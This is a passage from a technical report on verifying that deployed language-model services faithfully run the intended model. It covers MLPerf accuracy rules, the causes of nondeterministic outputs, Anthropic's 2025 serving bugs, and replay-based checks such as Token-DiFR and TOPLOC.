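Compiler developers compare results in a similar way. The compiler onnx-mlir turns ONNX models into programs for a particular processor. ONNX's documentation describes a script that runs a model through both onnx-mlir and a reference, then compares the intermediate results layer by layer. (A layer is one stage of the model, and a large language model has dozens.) A mistake in one layer changes the results of every layer after it, so comparing only the final outputs would show that something was wrong but not where. Developers can also compile the model twice, with optimization on and off, and compare the two programs' results. A difference suggests that the optimization is at fault,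 but this comparison can't reveal a mistake that both programs share.

A chip that passes all these tests can still run the wrong model, since the tests don't involve the deployed model's weights, sampling settings or any hidden instructions. The tests also may not cover the arithmetic in use. Providers often write their own *kernels*, small programs that run on the chip, and one kernel may combine several operations to save time. Testing the operations separately doesn't check the combined code.

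### Whole models

MLPerf Inference is a set of speed tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. Chip makers and other companies submit results showing how fast their systems run particular models. Since using less precise arithmetic is an easy way to go faster, MLPerf also sets a minimum accuracy.

MLPerf's organisers supply a reference implementation for each model, which fixes the code, the weights and the test data. Under an older version of the rules, it is the canonical implementation, and submissions have to be equivalent to it. It doesn't have to be fast, and MLCommons' *Text Summarization using LLAMA3_1-405b* advises people who want to benchmark a system to use the hardware vendor's implementation instead.

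In MLPerf's closed division, which is for like-for-like comparisons, companies may rewrite the software but must use the same model. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* forbid changing the weights except by quantization, and require 99% or 99.9% of the reference's accuracy, depending on the test. The targets below for the first three models come from MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, which covers versions up to 5.1 (2025). The targets for GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, come from MLCommons (2026) and apply to version 6.0.

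| Model | Required accuracy | Required length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 99% or 99.9% of a 32-bit reference | More than 90% of the reference's |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99% of a 16-bit reference | 90% to 110% of the reference's |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% of the reference | None listed |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 82.92% on competition mathematics, 74.95% on graduate-level science, 84.68% on coding | Within 10% of the reference's |

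The limits on length are there because a system could otherwise look faster without doing the job better. One that stops early finishes sooner, and one that pads its answers can produce more tokens per second.

The precision of the reference varies by model. For DeepSeek-R1, the table in *Benchmark Suite Results* gives a 16-bit reference, while MLCommons' announcement of the test gives an 8-bit one. The announcement is probably right, since DeepSeek released most of the weights in 8-bit form. If so, a company could match the reference perfectly without running the model at 16 bits.

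MLPerf tests GPT-OSS 120B for speed on summaries of medical articles, and for accuracy on three sets of much harder problems. Because the tests are separate, a company could in principle use a less accurate version of the model that needs less computing in the speed test. MLCommons therefore added a check that measures accuracy while the system runs in its speed-test mode. This check uses only the science questions, because running all three sets would take too much computing.

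Companies change their software constantly, and these changes can accidentally alter a model's output. Software improvements made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times as fast in version 6.1 of the MLPerf Inference benchmark, from September 2026, as in version 6.0, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

The 99% target applies to the overall score, so individual answers can change. The DeepSeek-R1 test has 4,388 problems. The reference solves about 3,594 of them, and a submission must solve 3,559 to pass. A submission could fail 500 problems that the reference solves, solve 470 that the reference fails, and still pass with 3,564. It would then differ from the reference on 970 problems, more than a fifth of the test. MLPerf marks submissions against an answer key and uses the reference only to set the pass mark.

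Developers of serving software need a closer comparison than this, and many of them use Transformers, an open-source library from Hugging Face, whose website hosts most published models. The library contains PyTorch code for hundreds of models, and a model's maker often helps add the code when the weights are released. The tests for vLLM, a widely used serving program, run the same prompts through Transformers and vLLM. Some tests require identical text. Others allow the texts to differ if, at the first point where they diverge, each program's token was among the other's most likely choices. The looser tests are necessary because numerical noise can change a token even when both programs are correct.

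Developers treat Transformers as the reference by convention, because a file of weights doesn't include the arithmetic that combines them and Transformers is the most convenient place to find it written out. There is usually no separate specification to settle a disagreement. If the Transformers code for a model contains a mistake, a serving program that copies the mistake will pass the check, and one that does the arithmetic as the model's maker intended may fail.

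Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) write in *DiFR* that a specification for running a language model must contain the model's architecture and weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and sampling seed. With all of these fixed, almost every token has only one right value for a given input.

### Whole services

Much of what can go wrong in a deployed system happens outside the model. A service may cut off a long document, stop an answer too early, or garble a *tool call*, which is a message in a fixed format that a model writes to have another program do something, such as search the web. The maker's own paid interface includes all these parts, so it is a natural standard for other companies that offer the same model, and some makers publish tests that compare those companies' services with it. Karvonen and colleagues cite results for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot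 AI, in which some providers reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on rough statistics about tool calls.

Outsiders can't see how the maker runs its interface, and the maker can change it at any time. The interface can also be faulty. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens. As a result, some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. If a checker had used that service as the reference during those weeks, a provider that ran the model correctly could have appeared to be at fault.

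When the maker has published the weights, a checker can run a trusted copy instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis does this for six models. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, it runs each model on vLLM or a similar program, SGLang, with the settings that the maker and the software's developers recommend, and counts that copy's score as 100%. It publishes the software versions and main settings so that others can build nearly the same reference. It gives each provider the same tests of tool calls, hard questions and long documents.

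Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 *endpoints*, each of which is one provider's version of one model. In November 2026, 24 of them scored significantly below the reference. Some of the other 79 may not match it either, because the margin of error on the overall score averages about 4.3 points either way. An endpoint that had lost 3% of the model's accuracy would often go undetected, whereas MLPerf would fail a system for losing more than 1%.

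The trusted copies run at different precisions. Artificial Analysis uses 16 bits for Muse Spark Open, a model from Meta, and 8 bits for GLM-5.3. For Kimi K3, it uses 4 bits for part of the model and 16 for the rest. These are the highest precisions recommended for each model, so a provider that uses 4-bit weights is not necessarily running a model below its recommended precision.

The software that runs the reference copy can need fixes. For Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis used a development version of SGLang and added a fix to the code that reads tool calls. Without that fix, the reference would presumably have failed some tool-call tests, lowering the standard for the other systems. Many providers also use SGLang or vLLM, so a bug in either could affect both the reference and the systems under test.

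### The trained model and the installed model

Aircraft engineers train a model on one computer and install it on another, so the model on the first computer can serve as the reference. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility and flight path prediction as uses for machine learning in aviation. Engineers can train such a model on large machines on the ground, but it has to fit on a small chip on board. They may quantize it and compile it for that chip, and either step can change what it computes.

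The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. EASA calls the result of training the *trained model* and the version that runs on the aircraft the *inference model*. Its guidance has separate steps for implementing the trained model and for verifying the inference model. EASA also asks for evidence that the conversion preserved the trained model's behaviour.

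The steps come from a W-shaped development process that EASA described in a 2021 report with the company Daedalean. In the first half of the W, engineers begin with requirements, then collect data, train the model and verify the result. In the second half, they implement the model on the target hardware, verify the inference model and return to the requirements.

For a model that finds the runway in a camera image, engineers can run recordings of past landings through both the trained model and the inference model and compare the positions they output. If both miss the runway in fog, the conversion has preserved the model's behavior, but the model is still dangerous. Engineers can catch that failure only by checking the model against its requirements, which might state how often it must find a runway in fog. The W includes both checks, so the trained model has to meet its requirements before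 it serves as the reference for the installed version.

EASA's paper is guidance, and the industry is writing a formal standard to go with it. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 and are preparing a document called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target publication date, while EUROCAE's website had given 31 December 2026.

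### Direct3D's parts and their AI counterparts

Most parts of the Direct3D arrangement have at least a rough counterpart in AI.

| Part | In Direct3D | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of what to compute | Microsoft's written rules | Written definitions of the operations, plus the model's architecture, weights, precision, sampling settings and seed |
| Slow, clear reference | REF | The ONNX and StableHLO interpreters and Arm's TOSA reference model for operations; often Transformers for whole models |
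| Fast reference | WARP | A trusted copy on serving software such as vLLM or SGLang |
| Device under test | A graphics card and its driver | The deployed system |
| Conformance suite | Microsoft's certification tests | Arm's tests for operations; MLPerf's accuracy tests for whole models |
| Tolerance | Limits in ULPs, or a share of the picture | Error bounds for operations; 99% or 99.9% of the reference's accuracy for whole models |
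| Specification of what the result should be | None; the developer looks at the picture | **Empty** |

The comparison with WARP is the loosest. WARP uses neither the graphics card nor its driver, while a trusted copy of a large model usually needs the same kind of chips as the deployed system, and often the same software. A trusted copy built for testing may also lack the capacity to handle customer traffic, so it can't always serve as a fallback.

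The weights, together with the code and settings, define what a model computes, but no one has a program that takes any question and returns the answer the model ought to give. Some companies publish written descriptions of how their models should behave, but a person or another model has to interpret them. Direct3D had the same gap, but it mattered less because a developer could easily see that a green sky was wrong, while a wrong answer about medicine or law may look right to the person who asked.

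## Why do two correct runs of the same model differ?

A checker can run the same weights as a provider, with the same settings and prompt, and still get a different answer. Often neither run is faulty, but the two rounded some numbers differently, and occasionally that changes a word.

### Why the order of addition varies

The results of long sums in a language model depend on the order of addition, just as dot products on graphics chips do. Language models also tend to use numbers with fewer bits. Many run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart, 65,536 times the gap in the 32-bit format.

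*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) uses a sum of four numbers, a + b + c + d, to explain why the order of addition varies. If a chip has only one request to process, most of its cores would be idle, so the software splits the sum. One core adds a and b, another adds c and d, and the chip then adds the results. If four requests arrive together, they provide enough work to keep the cores busy without splitting, so a single core adds a, b, c and d in turn.

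Suppose the four numbers are 0.5, 0.5, 0.002 and 0.003, and the chip rounds to bfloat16 after every addition. The split sum ends with 1 + 0.005, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding the numbers in order gives 1 + 0.002, which rounds to 1, and then 1 + 0.003, which also rounds to 1. Real chips usually keep running totals in a longer format, so their errors are smaller, but each layer of the model passes its errors on to the next.

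Serving software processes requests in groups called *batches*, whose size changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. Batch size affects rounding, so the rounding in one person's answer depends on how busy the server is. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), this is the main reason AI services give varying answers even with random choice switched off.

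Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and got identical bits every time. The result changed only with the size of the batch. One row of numbers gave results up to 1,669 apart, depending on whether the chip processed it alone or with 2,047 other rows. (This test exaggerates the effect, because it adds products of up to a million that largely cancel.)

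*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also reports that identical inputs produce identical bits as long as the chip model, the software versions, the quantization and the number of chips sharing the model stay the same. Code that adds partial results in whatever order the cores finish can still produce different bits, but such code has become rare in serving software.

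Changing any of those conditions can change the bits:

- **The chip.** Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that NVIDIA's software uses different kernels on different generations of chips. The units that multiply matrices also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations.
- **The number of chips.** The chips that share a large model have to add up their partial results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes how a different split gives a different order of addition.
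- **The way the software divides up the text.** A model reads a prompt many tokens at a time but writes its answer one token at a time. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that reading 100 tokens and then writing 50 groups the additions differently from reading all 150. A checker who feeds a finished answer back through a trusted copy therefore gets slightly different numbers, even on an identical machine.

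Other users' requests can change more than the order of addition. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch, because an expert may have limited capacity. If other users' tokens have filled an expert, the next token may go to a different one or skip that step. The model then uses different weights, which is a bigger change than rounding. Some 8-bit quantization methods create a similar dependence. They use a single scale for all the numbers in a batch, so an unusually large number in one request affects the rounding in all the others.

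### From a small difference to a different text

Suppose the two leading logits are 10.02 and 10.01, and noise can shift either by 0.02. With random sampling switched off, the software picks the first token. In another run, noise lowers the first logit to 10.00, and the software picks the second token. From then on, the model is continuing a different text, so the error can spread to later tokens, unlike an error in a single pixel.

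Using the same sampling seed does not prevent this. If those two tokens were the only candidates, the first would have a probability of 50.25% in one run and 49.75% in the other. If the software picks the first token whenever its random number is below that probability, a random number of 0.5 would select the first token in one run and the second in the other.

Noise of 0.02 is not unusually large. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was about to write either "know" or "have". In one run "know" was more likely, by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in another "have" was more likely, by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two logits changed by about 0.125 from one run to the other.

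Most tokens are not such close calls. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server, with 512 tokens in each answer. The two versions of an answer usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. But after the first difference, most pairs hardly matched. Longer answers are more likely to differ because they contain more chances for a close call. If noise changed one token in 1,000, only about 37% of 1,000-token answers would be unchanged.

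Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling switched off. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A checker who compared the texts would have found a mismatch in most pairs, even though the service was working correctly.

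Over many questions, such differences mostly cancel out. Xin and colleagues gave a model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording of its responses changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. The three scores were 93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01%, a gap of four problems between the best and the worst.

The effect on a score is larger when the test is small and the answers are long. Yuan and colleagues ran a model that reasons at length on 30 competition problems, using 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On a test like that, a provider could score several points below the reference because of noise alone.

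### Making the runs match

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing *batch-invariant* kernels, which add the numbers in the same order however many requests are in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

This approach is slower because it divides up the work the same way however busy the server is, and the best way for a quiet server is not the best for a busy one. In a test with a smaller model and 1,000 short answers, vLLM normally took 26 seconds. The lab's first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes based on this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode in the same month as the lab's experiment.

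Deterministic serving slows down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. In January 2026, they suggested that this might be why people mostly used deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

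LLM-42 generates the answer with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the last token that matched. The recomputation acts as a small reference inside the serving software, and the system runs it only for requests that need repeatable answers. More than half of those requests needed no correction.

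CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the ordinary kernels in another way. Most of these kernels give the same result for a request wherever it is in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model generates text, and processes each prompt separately. In one example, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun.

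By November 2026, the slowdown from deterministic serving had shrunk much further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results differ because software switches between kernels as the load changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of kernels in advance to suit the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, while the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. However, the provider has to predict its traffic fairly well. In the worst case they measured, settings chosen for one kind of traffic took more than four times as long on another.

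All these methods guarantee matching bits only if the chips, the software and the number format stay the same. CoRun and Detent also require the same number of chips. A checker that uses a different kind of chip has no guarantee of matching bits, even if the provider uses batch-invariant kernels.

Higher precision reduces these differences, because smaller rounding errors rarely change the order of the top two tokens. When Yuan and colleagues switched from bfloat16 to 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in accuracy across their 12 setups almost disappeared. They also built LayerCast, which saves memory by storing most of the weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32. According to Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast brought the share of problems with diverging answers below 3.4%.

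LayerCast makes differences rare but doesn't remove their cause. Cooper and colleagues used it for seven matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA chips, and none gave identical bits on all three. The largest difference was about five millionths of the output's scale, so the chosen tokens would usually still be the same.

Cooper and colleagues then wrote kernels, called ReproFuse, in which the order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices. The kernels use the chip's ordinary multiply-add instruction, whose result the IEEE 754 standard fixes exactly, instead of the undocumented matrix units. All seven multiplications then matched on all three generations. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, although LayerCast is slower than ordinary serving. ReproFuse covers the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work, but other parts, such as the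 attention step that relates tokens to each other, could still differ between chips.

### When training and serving software disagree

Developers also want matching bits for reinforcement learning, in which a model answers problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fast serving software usually writes the answers, and separate training software then recomputes the probability of each token. The usual method assumes that the same model did both, but noise makes the two programs behave like slightly different models.

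In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, this mismatch made the model's scores collapse partway through training. The scores did not collapse when the lab made the two programs' results match bit for bit, or when it applied a statistical correction for the mismatch.

Xin and colleagues found that, in a standard setup, the training software exactly reproduced the probabilities of only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens, depending on the training step. In a separate test with a small model, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With Detent and matching training software, it rose to 0.843. They chose a training recipe known to collapse, so the test shows that the mismatch can ruin training but not how often it does.

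*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels that the company DeepSeek built for one of its main models. They are intended to give the same bits in initial training, later training and serving, with little loss of speed. DeepSeek stopped splitting the sums in most matrix multiplications. For attention, it wrote one kernel that uses a single core for each text and another that uses several cores but adds the numbers in the same order. A smaller provider might not be able to afford this much specialised engineering.

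### Telling noise from a fault

A difference that looks like noise may come from a change in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt format for one Llama model inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date in the prompt changed, and the resulting differences in output seemed to come from the chips. The changed date accounted for differences on up to 37.6% of prompts in tests that otherwise showed none.

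Real faults can also be mistaken for normal variation. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the habit of assuming that a failed test reflects only rounding and loosening its tolerance. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor or inconsistent answers. The complaints looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced them to three bugs in its serving systems.

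The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to a peak of 16% on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected fewer than four requests in a million, so a checker who tested 10,000 requests there would probably have missed it.

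The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used Google's AI chips, called TPUs. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which caused the Thai and Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The third bug did start with rounding. The model calculated its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler for the TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could therefore produce different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes the software dropped that token altogether. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely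 tokens. For certain batch sizes, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the problem on Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Karvonen and colleagues treat the dropped tokens and the foreign characters as one bug, but Anthropic's account gives them separate causes.

The third bug shows why the size of a rounding error is not enough to identify a fault. Ordinary noise can swap two tokens that were almost equally likely, and either one is a reasonable choice. In this bug, a discrepancy of similar size removed the most likely token from consideration, even if it was much more likely than the rest. The symptoms were also intermittent, like those of noise. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

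Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An answer can still earn full marks after a bad token. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints seem contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made reported failures harder to examine.

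Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and moved more operations to 32-bit precision, accepting what it called a "minor efficiency impact". It added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live and developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use, since a test on a separate server cannot detect misrouted requests.

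Deterministic serving would make some of these faults easier to find. If a service should match its reference bit for bit, an engineer can investigate any difference without first deciding whether it is too big to be noise. But Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chips, from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and a single bit-exact reference for all three would be hard to build. Karvonen and colleagues expect checkers to keep needing statistical methods that allow for some noise.

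Complaints about Claude Code rose again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code and related products, and found that the serving systems were unaffected. A checker who sent the same input to the model and to a trusted copy would have found no fault, because the changes were in the products built around the model.

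## How is a deployed model checked by replaying its outputs on a trusted copy?

When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, two correct runs of a model can choose different ones and go on to produce different answers, so comparing finished answers is a poor way to find faults. In replay, the checker sends a prompt to the provider, then feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into the trusted copy. At each position, the copy computes its logits for the next token, and the checker scores how well the provider's token fits them. The copy then continues from the provider's token, even if it would have picked another, so a disagreement at token 103 doesn't invalidate the comparison at token 104.

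Replay also takes fairly little computing time, because a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

### The same seed on both sides

Suppose the trusted copy gives three tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 51, 46 and 3 per cent. An honest provider will send C about once in 33 tries, so a single C proves very little.

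Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference) is the main method in the paper by Karvonen and colleagues. It removes most of this uncertainty by giving the provider and the checker the same sampling seed, so the trusted copy can repeat the random choice the provider should have made.

The method uses the way vLLM and most other modern serving programs choose tokens. For every token in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's logit. The token with the highest total wins. Token i gets the total

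zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ, with gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the logit, T is the temperature and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The two logarithms give the noise a shape called the Gumbel distribution. With noise of that shape, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.

The same seed gives the provider and the checker the same noise, so only a difference in their logits can make them choose different tokens. The score is the gap between two of the trusted copy's totals:

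score = z(the copy's choice) − z(the provider's token)

At a temperature of 1, logits of 5.00, 4.90 and 2.00 give the probabilities above. Suppose the seed produces noise of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 4.90 | 0.25 | 5.15 | 0 |
| C | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 2.85 |

The provider should have sent B. If it sent A, the score is only 0.05, and two correct runs can easily differ by that much. If it sent C, rounding would have to shift the logits by 2.85, which is not believable. Without the seed, A would have looked like the best choice and C like an unlikely but valid sample.

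Many services sample only from a shortlist of likely tokens. If the provider's token is not on the trusted copy's shortlist, its score is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap all scores. The cap also keeps a few outliers from dominating the average.

### Setting the threshold

A checker averages the scores of many tokens and flags the provider if the average is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the checker runs the model on trusted hardware, in set-ups that count as correct, and scores the results the same way. These runs, called the *calibration set*, show how large the average gets when nothing is wrong.

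Microsoft specified in advance how much error a graphics chip's arithmetic could have. Token-DiFR instead sets its tolerance to the error measured on machines known to be running the model correctly, so the choice of those machines affects which outputs pass.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine configurations on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer. The paper's text gives a total of about a million tokens per configuration, but its table lists between 0.4 and 0.8 million.

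The reference configuration was vLLM on a single NVIDIA H200 chip, with 16-bit numbers. Four other configurations were also honest. Two used A100 chips, either one or four of them, one used four H200s, and one replaced vLLM with Transformers. Each of the remaining four had a single fault:

- 4-bit weights.
- An 8-bit cache. (The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so that the software doesn't have to compute them again.)
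- A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.
- The wrong sampling seed.

### What the scores reveal

In honest runs, more than 98% of the provider's tokens matched the trusted copy's. Where they differed, rounding could typically have produced only two or three different tokens, so a dishonest provider could change very little without being detected. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the same kind of seeded replay, on a separate verification server, to catch an attacker who hides stolen weights in a model's answers.

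Faulty configurations also matched the trusted copy most of the time, often on more than 95% of tokens when the fault was minor. A matching token doesn't reveal the fault, so the checker needs many tokens to detect it. The table below gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each number is the chance that a batch of tokens from the faulty configuration scores higher than a batch from an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

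| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Three hundred tokens, roughly the length of one long answer, are enough to detect 4-bit weights. A checker who wants very few false alarms needs somewhat more. When the researchers allowed false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches, the score was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. They drew each batch at random from many answers, so the result is evidence about a service as a whole and only weak evidence about any one reply.

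### Which differences are acceptable?

The results for the temperature fault were poor because Karvonen and colleagues pooled several honest configurations of Qwen3-30B-A3B in the calibration set, and the differences between these configurations were larger than the effect of a small temperature change. When the checker used the same type of chip, number of chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to find this fault. For the two smaller models, pooling made almost no difference.

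Pooling also hid a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. A simple average is bad at finding rare faults because the unaffected tokens dilute them. When the researchers ignored all scores below the 99.99th percentile, the same method perfectly separated batches with the bug from batches without it at 10,000 tokens. They recommend that checkers run several such detectors, each suited to a different kind of fault.

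The strangest result came from Transformers, the library that many developers treat as the reference for whole models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, replacing vLLM with Transformers gave an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the 8-bit cache and 0.05 for the 4-bit weights. By this measure, an honest run with a standard library was about as far from the reference as a model with badly reduced precision, although the 4-bit model did produce more tokens that were missing from the trusted copy's shortlist (1.1% against 0.24%).

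Karvonen and colleagues left Transformers out of the calibration set for their main results, because including it would have made the threshold too loose to catch the 8-bit cache. But leaving it out means that a provider that uses Transformers will fail. They write that users must decide whether to accept such a difference as noise or flag it, and I think they are right that no statistical method can settle this.

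They also suggest an easier way to set the threshold. The checker runs the reference with a small deliberate fault, such as the 8-bit cache, and accepts anything that scores no worse. This at least makes explicit which fault the checker tolerates.

### Checking five providers

To test ordinary traffic, a checker needs the provider to accept a seed from the customer and turn it into noise by a known procedure. vLLM's procedure is public and is only a few dozen lines of code. At a temperature of 0 there is no noise, so the checker needs no seed and can just see whether the provider sent the token with the highest logit.

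In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens and scored them against a 16-bit trusted copy. For comparison, they also scored their own runs with 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights.

Groq scored between the 16-bit run and the run with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights and scored like the 8-bit run. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. The researchers read the outputs from Cerebras and DeepInfra and found that both companies used an older prompt format, with an older system prompt. This probably explains a good part of the difference, but the researchers did not separate it from other possible causes.

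A high score therefore shows that the provider is running something different from the reference, but not necessarily something worse. A low score at temperature 0 is also limited evidence, because it applies only to requests at that temperature, and most customers use a higher one. The researchers also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft tokens that the large model accepts or rejects.

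### Comparing internal values

Comparing tokens can miss errors, because a model can compute slightly wrong logits and still choose the right token. The numbers that a model's layers pass to each other, called *activations*, show these errors immediately, but there are too many to send in full. For each token, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers, which take up 8,192 bytes.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends only the largest activations. Once every 32 tokens, its software finds the 128 largest and records their positions and values. The largest activations hardly vary between correct runs, but small ones often result from two large numbers nearly cancelling, so rounding can change them completely.

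The software then compresses this record by treating each position and value as a point and finding a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. Just as only one line passes through two different points, only one polynomial of degree at most 127 passes through 128 points with different positions. The software therefore sends only the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at 2 bytes each. Decoding them requires another 2 bytes, so the whole fingerprint takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the 262,144 bytes that the full activations would need.

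The checker replays the answer on a trusted copy and compares the 128 values. The provider fails if more than 38 have a different exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size), or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different chips and with different attention software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125.

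Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. But they chose the thresholds after analysing the error statistics from these same tests, so the check could be less accurate on a new type of chip. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and suspect that a checker can reliably tell the two apart only by using the same hardware and attention software as the provider.

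Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, mixes the activations instead of selecting some of them. The provider and the checker agree on a random matrix P, which turns the 4,096 activations a into a list f = Pa of perhaps only 8 numbers. Each number is a random weighted sum of all the activations. The provider sends f, the checker computes its own list f̂ from the trusted copy, and the score is the distance ‖f − f̂‖. This works because random mixing of this kind roughly preserves distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so two lists of activations that are far apart usually stay far apart after compression.

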